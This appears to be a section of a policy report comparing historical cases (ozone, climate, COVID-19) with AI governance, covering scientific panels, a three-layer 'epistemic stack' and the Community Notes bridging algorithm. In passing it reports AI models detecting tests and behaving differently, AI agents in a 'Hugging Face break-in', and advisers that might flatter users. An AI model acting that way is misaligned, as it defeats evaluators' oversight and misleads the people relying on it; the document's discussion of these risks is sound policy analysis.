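In public the company stressed uncertainty. Supran and Oreskes reported in 2017 that about 80% of its internal documents and scientific papers on the causes of climate change acknowledged that it was real and human-caused, while 81% of its newspaper advertorials expressed doubt. Mobil had placed many of the advertorials before it merged with Exxon in 1999, so the contrast is partly between two companies. But the strategy was common in the industry. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as getting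 average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. Such a campaign works if people think scientists are still arguing and each person thinks others remain unconvinced, as in the surveys of misjudged climate opinion. It doesn't have to convince anyone that the planet isn't warming.

Organised efforts to cast doubt on climate science probably delayed action, but they can't explain all of the delay. In July 1997 American senators voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Some of the 95 fully accepted the science.

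Costs may explain more. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) compares the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the Montreal treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the American cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* argues that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined. But Sunstein notes that, because greenhouse gases accumulate, even ending all American and Chinese emissions would not have greatly reduced the climate problem.

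The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that this comparison understates the differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit estimates also depend on what economists know. If they underrated the damage from warming in the 1990s, the senators' caution rested partly on that mistake.

In *Lessons from the “Ozone Hole”* (2011), Benedick blamed the way governments negotiated, complaining about 15 years of annual climate conferences for more than 190 countries. A smaller group might have moved faster, but it would still have faced an unusually large number of polluters. In a remark quoted in a comment under Pielke's essay, the former Dutch environment minister Pieter Winsemius pointed out that only 38 companies made CFCs. "You can put them all in one room," he said, adding that this was not possible with everyone who produces carbon dioxide. Climate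 policy became easier after the price of solar power fell by about 90% in the 2010s, much as ozone policy had become easier once Du Pont had an alternative to CFCs to sell.

### COVID-19: one country, two sets of beliefs

Ending the COVID-19 pandemic depended on a technology. Americans had access to the same published figures about the virus but drew very different conclusions. In July 2020, Pew found that 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans considered it a major threat to public health. Political leaders helped create the gap. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February that the virus was deadlier than a bad flu, and in March that he liked to play it down because he didn't want to create a panic, which Eisenhower's advisers had also worried about.

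Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied two Fox News hosts. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the coronavirus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity dismissed the danger for several more weeks. People choose what they watch, so comparing the two audiences directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the times people usually watched television, which depend partly on when the sun sets, to predict which show they were likely to see. Counties where viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was one standard deviation higher had about 30% more cases in mid-March and over 20% more deaths two weeks later. Hannity had stopped dismissing the danger by then, so the study measures the effect of a few weeks' delay. The estimate could still be wrong if places with different viewing hours also differed in some other way that affected how the virus spread.

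Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) matched about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations from 2017. They estimated excess deaths in each party, meaning deaths above the number expected from people's age, their county and earlier death rates. Before all adults could get a Covid-19 vaccine, the excess death rate differed little between the parties. Afterwards it was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated.

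The researchers didn't know who had been vaccinated or what each person died of. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in their health, jobs or access to hospitals. But such differences existed before the vaccine, when the gap was small, so they are unlikely to explain why it widened. The effects of belief and loyalty are harder to separate, because some people may have refused the vaccine to show which side they were on, whatever they thought of the evidence.

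The US government acted on COVID-19 despite divided beliefs. In March 2020 the Senate passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to none, and officials from both parties funded vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. People's interests were harder to reconcile. A restaurant owner, a teacher and a nursing-home resident could agree on the death rate and still want different rules. Beliefs mattered most once there was a vaccine and each person had to decide whether to take it.

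Trust may matter as much as information. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries found that ratings of pandemic preparedness didn't predict infection rates, but that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. However, rich, equal and well-run countries tend to have more trust, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

### Who had to act

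The four cases differ in how many people had to change what they did, which largely explains why knowledge had to spread more widely in some than in others.

| Case | Who had to act | What they knew | Alternative available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Two or three governments | Their own arsenals, and guesses about the others' | None that a rival trusted |
| Ozone | A few dozen companies and their governments | A joint assessment that included its uncertainties | Yes, for many uses |
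| Climate | Almost everyone who burns fuel | A joint assessment, which companies disputed in public | Expensive for the first 20 years |
| COVID-19 vaccination | Each adult | The same figures, with different beliefs about them | A free vaccine |

Shared knowledge was clearly not sufficient for collective action. Governments approved the IPCC's findings, and coal use still rose. It is harder to tell whether shared knowledge was necessary. The Montreal Protocol didn't need settled science or an attentive public, but the negotiators might not have agreed without their joint assessment. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans needed even less shared knowledge. Congress acted on a three-year-old hypothesis because manufacturers already had alternatives and a mistake would have done little harm. How much people must know before they act seems to depend on how much they would lose by being wrong.

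Shared knowledge probably led Du Pont to decide sooner, and better-informed beliefs would probably have saved lives in the pandemic. The nuclear case doesn't show whether shared knowledge helps, because the government never gave the public the facts that the Oppenheimer panel wanted people to have.

Political agreement also produced some of the knowledge. Governments chose to commission the ozone assessment and to found the IPCC. In 1985 the British government, which opposed strict controls on CFCs, stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole. Benedick says that American chemical manufacturers provided the money instead because they wanted the question settled one way or the other. In the pandemic, party loyalty shaped what many people believed. So when historians find shared knowledge and a good decision together, they can't assume that the knowledge came first.

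Four famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about dangers that caused a crisis or a treaty, and may overlook those that a few competent officials handled quietly. Including those cases would make broad public knowledge look less important.

### What is different about AI

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, and its first scientific review was planned for 1990. A country debating an AI slowdown may not have that long if METR is right about Anthropic's pace. But fast progress can also bring evidence sooner. The Hugging Face break-in gave people a real incident to discuss, whereas researchers found the ozone hole 11 years after the hypothesis.

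A greater difficulty is that private companies own the evidence about AI. The British team in Antarctica didn't need Du Pont's permission to measure ozone, and academics could check Exxon's forecasts with their own climate models. Outsiders can't independently check a frontier developer's unreleased AI models, so even a scientific panel like the IPCC would depend on what the companies let it see. Eisenhower had the authority to publish what his government knew, but a president who wants to publish what an AI company knows has to persuade the company or find a law that compels it to disclose it.

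As with CFCs, the companies that make the most capable AI models are still few enough to fit in Winsemius's room, so a limit on training runs would need only a few signatures, although some would have to come from China. Rules about using AI, like rules about using fossil fuels, would affect more than a billion people, and would depend much more on what those people believed. AI also has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator that used another gas was just as good as one that used CFCs, but people want AI for what it can do, and some of the same abilities make it dangerous.

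The ozone comparison also has a flaw that better access wouldn't fix. Chlorine destroys ozone whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The evaluators could therefore agree, publish everything, and still be wrong about what a model will do once people are using it.

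## Institutions and tools for building shared knowledge

The negotiators in Montreal could all work from the same scientific assessment. Two international bodies now produce similar assessments for AI, and software designers want to help ordinary readers evaluate individual claims. Institutions and tools like these are useless if people ignore them. They can make knowledge more reliable, give more people access to it, or turn it into common knowledge, but few do all three.

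### Two scientific bodies

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and leads a team of more than 30 writers. For the 2026 report, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one adviser, but governments do not choose the writers. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on drafts, and the writers had full discretion over which comments to accept (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

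No government can veto a sentence in the AI report. Governments approve the climate panel's text line by line, which is slower and can weaken the text, though afterwards every government has publicly accepted it and knows that the others have too. But a minister can ignore the AI report without contradicting anything their government has agreed to.

The UK government says the 2024 interim report highlights areas of consensus and dissent. Contributors to the 2026 edition range from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect institutions to limit how fast AI changes society. A finding that passes review by people with such different views deserves some weight, though none of them necessarily endorses it. The 2026 edition came out in February, months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

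The UN's panel is newer and more political. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended, by 117 votes to 2 with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American delegate as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

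The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its Preliminary Report in about three months. Its members broadly agree with the text, but none has to endorse every point. Britain had urged them to publish their rules for handling disagreements. The panel presented the report to governments in Geneva in July and plans its first full report for 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's latest output is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in published on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The panel concluded that stopping the agents involved doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones, but it gave no probability of losing control. It reviewed safety practices from aviation and nuclear power without recommending any.

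The brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that, on the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. The brief can hardly have caused a declaration made the day it was published. Neither body has existed long enough to show whether governments decide differently after reading its work.

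The United States is the most important absentee. Its government commented on drafts of the 2026 safety report but declined to back the final version, and it opposed the UN panel, though two Americans sit on the panel in a personal capacity. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has 15%. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it can do little about the fear of a rival's weapons that drives part of the AI race.

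Legislators should be careful about treating the safety report and the UN panel as independent sources. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two more members of the panel were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel's Preliminary Report also cites the safety report for its account of the "evidence dilemma". If Bengio's team misjudged something, the UN panel may well have repeated the mistake.

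Both bodies are most useful to governments with little expertise of their own, which the UN panel says include many rich ones. They can also be frank about gaps in what is known. The panel warns that AI is contributing to the gradual erosion of the shared reality that democratic debate needs, but it also says that scientists still poorly understand how individual conversations with AI lead to effects on whole societies. That is a reason to treat the claim of erosion as a serious hypothesis rather than an established fact.

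### One claim in three layers

Few citizens will read a long assessment to check one claim from a news story. Goldhaber and Sourbut's "full epistemic stack" would let them start from the claim. Its main layers are ingestion, structure and assessment. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before illustrates what each layer would do.

Ingestion means recording observations with their origins. For METR's estimate, the observations would include Anthropic's test scores, the staff polls and the interviews, each with a date and the name of whoever vouches for it. Where Anthropic redacted the evidence, the record could contain only METR's statement that it exists.

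The structure links these records, first by showing which claims rest on which evidence. METR's estimate, for example, rests partly on the published scores and partly on evidence that readers can't see. The forecasters who changed their minds after METR's report would be linked to it, so a reader could see that ten alarmed forecasters were relying on one investigation.

The structure layer also attaches each objection or reply to the part of the argument it addresses. Toby Ord's objection that one unusually large training run inflated the trend belongs next to the test scores. Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR didn't rely mainly on those scores belongs next to the link between the scores and METR's conclusion. A reader who had seen only Ord's figure of 1.4 in a headline would then also find the reply.

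In the assessment layer, readers decide what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut don't want the system to impose a single score, because people differ in whom they trust and why. A reader who trusts METR's judgement of the hidden evidence may settle near 2, and one who ignores that evidence may settle near 1.4.

The software would show them that they disagree about the hidden evidence and not the arithmetic, and it would show a legislature which documents to ask for, but it can't determine who is right. The stack therefore mainly improves access. It could also make people more honest, even if few use it, provided that everyone who publishes a claim knows that anyone can easily trace it.

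Goldhaber and Sourbut say they have a long list of overambitious projects of this kind that achieved little, and that distribution and uptake are plausibly the biggest challenge. Two of Google's products suggest why. In 2009 Google launched Sidewiki, which let people attach comments to any web page, and closed it about two years later. ClaimReview, a standard label that lets computers find the claim and the verdict in a fact-check, did better because Google displayed the verdicts in its search results, but in June 2025 Google announced that it would stop displaying them. Fact-checkers can still add the labels, but readers are less likely to come across them.

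Goldhaber and Sourbut hope to avoid this by having chatbots, browsers and social networks use the layers on people's behalf. Nobody would need to install anything, but the companies behind those products would decide whether the system reached anyone.

### Sketches and working tools

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools that overlap with the stack. Forethought wrote the sketches to help people imagine what is possible, so they contain more design than evidence.

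| Sketch | Already available | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Notes on the social network X, some written by bots | Similar notes on any web page |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Early tools that assess a text | Flags on misleading sentences as people read |
| Reliability tracking | Early prototypes | Public records of how well a person's claims, predictions and promises have held up |
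| Epistemic virtue evals | Tests for some faults, such as flattery | A regular public ranking of AI models by qualities such as calibration and lack of bias |
| Provenance tracing | Ordinary links and citations | The full trail of evidence behind any claim |

Cost makes these tools better suited to widely read texts than to private reading. Forethought estimates that an AI could check a short post and draft a note for 1 to 10 cents. If 10,000 people read the post, even 10 cents comes to a thousandth of a cent per reader. Checking the rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour at late-2025 prices, and possibly hundreds of dollars.

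Forethought expects the social obstacles to be greater. A reliability tracker has to attract users, earn their trust and avoid being sued, and politicians with bad records will have a strong incentive to call it biased or set up a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI's September promises to let in outside evaluators would make a good first entry, because anyone could check in a year whether the companies had let them in.

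### How Community Notes picks a note

Of the tools in the table, only Community Notes has both a mass audience and years of public data. Users of X propose notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide. X's algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, a method called bridging. It fits this equation to the ratings:

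- predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who like most notes and low for harsh critics. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to declare a political view. The note term measures how helpful people find the note after the algorithm has accounted for the other terms. Under the main rule, X shows a note to everyone if its note term reaches about 0.40.

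Suppose someone posts that the country's limit on computing power would outlaw gaming computers. Note A says only industry stooges oppose the limit. Note B links to the bill, which applies only to enormous training runs. The raters are 80 supporters of the limit and 20 opponents. All are equally generous, so their rater terms are zero. The average across all notes is 0.30.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
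| Average rating from 80 supporters | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from 20 opponents | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Simple average | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint match | +0.45 for supporters, −0.45 for opponents | 0 |
| Note term | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For note A, the supporters' rating is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the opponents' is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.05. Note A wins on a simple average because its side has more raters, but its popularity comes mostly from the viewpoint match. Note B has no such help, so its ratings raise its own term. (The real algorithm also pulls every term towards zero, and pulls the note term harder than the viewpoints, so a note needs strong evidence of broad appeal.)

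A note that passes informs readers and also creates a little common knowledge. Everyone who sees the post sees the same note, and anyone who knows how the system works also knows that people from different camps found it helpful.

### Accurate but late

The notes that X displays seem reliable, at least on subjects with good public sources. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97.5% of them accurate.

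Notes also reduce sharing. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared those that received one with similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%, but over a post's whole life, reposts were only about 12% lower. These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied the introduction of the whole system and found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts, probably for the same reason.

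The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. Many of the rest were surely bad or unnecessary, but good notes can also go unpublished. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) picked 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had proposed accurate notes, and found that X wasn't showing those notes to all users on 209 of them (74%). The Center is a campaign group that X had sued, and it chose the posts, so its figure isn't an estimate for the whole site.

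Suppose one camp gives an accurate note an average rating of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. In the equation, its note term is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so X doesn't show the note. The method is therefore least useful on the questions that divide people most, where a shared set of facts would be most valuable.

AI could help produce the notes faster. In 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, although people still decide which ones appear. Haiwen Li and colleagues (2026) ran an AI writer on the live site for three months, and it wrote about 1,600 notes. Raters with different political views scored its notes higher than human notes on the same posts. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the raters were ordinary users of the system.

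But more notes don't help if nobody rates them. The Digital Democracy Institute found one automated account, devoted to cryptocurrency scams, that had submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which about 3% appeared. AI notes could use up raters' time in the same way that mass comments use up a government agency's. Forethought suggests using AI to predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful, and publishing those before the ratings come in. Notes would then appear hours sooner, when a false story is spreading fastest, but until the ratings came in, readers would depend on an AI's prediction of what people will agree on.

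### Who runs the system

Anyone who controls a tool that many people rely on for facts gains power over what those people believe, because they can distort its algorithm as well as repair it. In February 2025, during a dispute over the Ukrainian president's approval ratings, X's owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and said X was working to fix this.

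X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders could carry out most of these studies and would have a good chance of noticing if X biased the scoring. But the owner could still close the system or hide notes.

Goldhaber and Sourbut would go further and have no central party store or process the information. Several bodies, somewhat like public libraries, could each maintain a collection and let others endorse or criticise it. New claims would be added without deleting old ones, so anyone who wanted to suppress an argument could only reply to it. But nobody can read everything in such a record, and most people will see only a summary. Goldhaber and Sourbut admit that summarising can reintroduce bias, so there should be several competing summaries.

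### Distrust of the institutions

Better information may not persuade people who distrust its source. The American delegate objected to the UN panel on grounds of sovereignty and the limits of the UN's role, concerns that better science from the panel would not address. Ukraine abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank.

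Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* proposes that the panel publish each member's interests. The European Medicines Agency does this in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a committee review its members' declarations in confidence. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but outsiders can check a list of employers and shareholdings more easily than a promise. The panel's funding could also raise doubts about its independence, since it comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from the technology industry. Publishing interests would do more to reassure critics like Ukraine than people who reject the UN itself.

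Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) showed 1,810 Americans posts with different kinds of fact-checks. People trusted community notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. Who wrote the explanation mattered less. An institution that people distrust may therefore do better to show its evidence than to ask for trust.

### When both sides are wrong

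Bridging finds what people with different views agree on, and they can agree on a mistake. Before 1974, people of all views would probably have approved a note calling CFCs harmless. A shared bias unrelated to the viewpoints the algorithm measures can also distort its results. If nearly all raters live in one country, supporters of both its parties might rate a note highly because it flatters the country.

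The best reply is that bridging doesn't have to establish truth by itself, because note writers usually cite sources that readers can open. The study of vaccine notes suggests that notes that win agreement across camps tend to be accurate when good sources exist. A question like how soon AI will outperform its developers has no settled answer to cite. A bridging system could still present each side's view fairly, but it shouldn't display the most widely accepted forecast as fact. Scientific panels are better suited to such questions because they can report a minority view that most people find unconvincing.

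### Companies and governments that gain from delay

ExxonMobil had good forecasts of global warming, but they weren't enough to make it act. Similarly, a company that profits from selling the next AI model, or a government that thinks it is winning the AI race, may understand the danger well and still prefer to wait. Laws that require disclosure, and auditors who can check what is disclosed, at least make it harder for them to claim they didn't know.

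Shared knowledge can also change the consequences of delay. A developer can tell customers that the science is uncertain as long as they can't easily find out what it knew. A public record of its promises would give voters, investors and its own staff something specific to hold against it. But this works only if they have some power over the company and care enough to use it; otherwise, the remedy has to be political.

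In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a near future in which everyone has a trusted AI adviser. The advisers would have "good epistemics", meaning they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true, and "shared epistemics", meaning a common foundation that lets advisers and people trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber argues that if an uncontrolled acceleration of AI really were dangerous, these advisers would warn their users against it, and humanity could coordinate on that advice.

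People would coordinate through common knowledge. Each adviser could point out that nearly everyone else has an equally good adviser and is probably reaching the same conclusion. Goldhaber expects this to set off a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their views to themselves discover that they are a large majority. Advisers to governments would explain how a rival was likely to see each move and which inspections could reassure both sides. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them.

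This could work for the two developers who each needed to be 60% sure that the other would slow down. If both had advisers that reasoned from the same evidence, and both knew it, each could predict what the other's adviser would recommend and might well become confident enough to slow down. But in a prisoner's dilemma, an honest adviser that served only its client would recommend racing. The adviser could still help design inspections that made racing less attractive, but the developers would have to want them.

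Goldhaber himself gives several reasons for doubt. Advisers might flatter their users, AI companies might bias them against talk of catastrophe, and many products would falsely claim to be truthful. It may also be too hard to verify that their advice is wise. An adviser can build a record on elections or drug trials within a few years, but that record is weak evidence of how well it would judge a catastrophe that has never happened.

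Shared standards could also spread a shared mistake, as could relying on any single aggregator. It would be safer for different organisations to build advisers from different data, with all of the advisers following the same rules, such as showing their sources and stating probabilities that others can score. People could then look for errors where the advisers disagree.

Goldhaber's last worry is that making an AI adviser trustworthy may take much longer than making it clever. A legislature could start using AI advisers before anyone has solved that problem. It could ask several from competing companies the same questions about a proposed limit on computing power, publish all the answers, and have its own experts examine the disagreements first.
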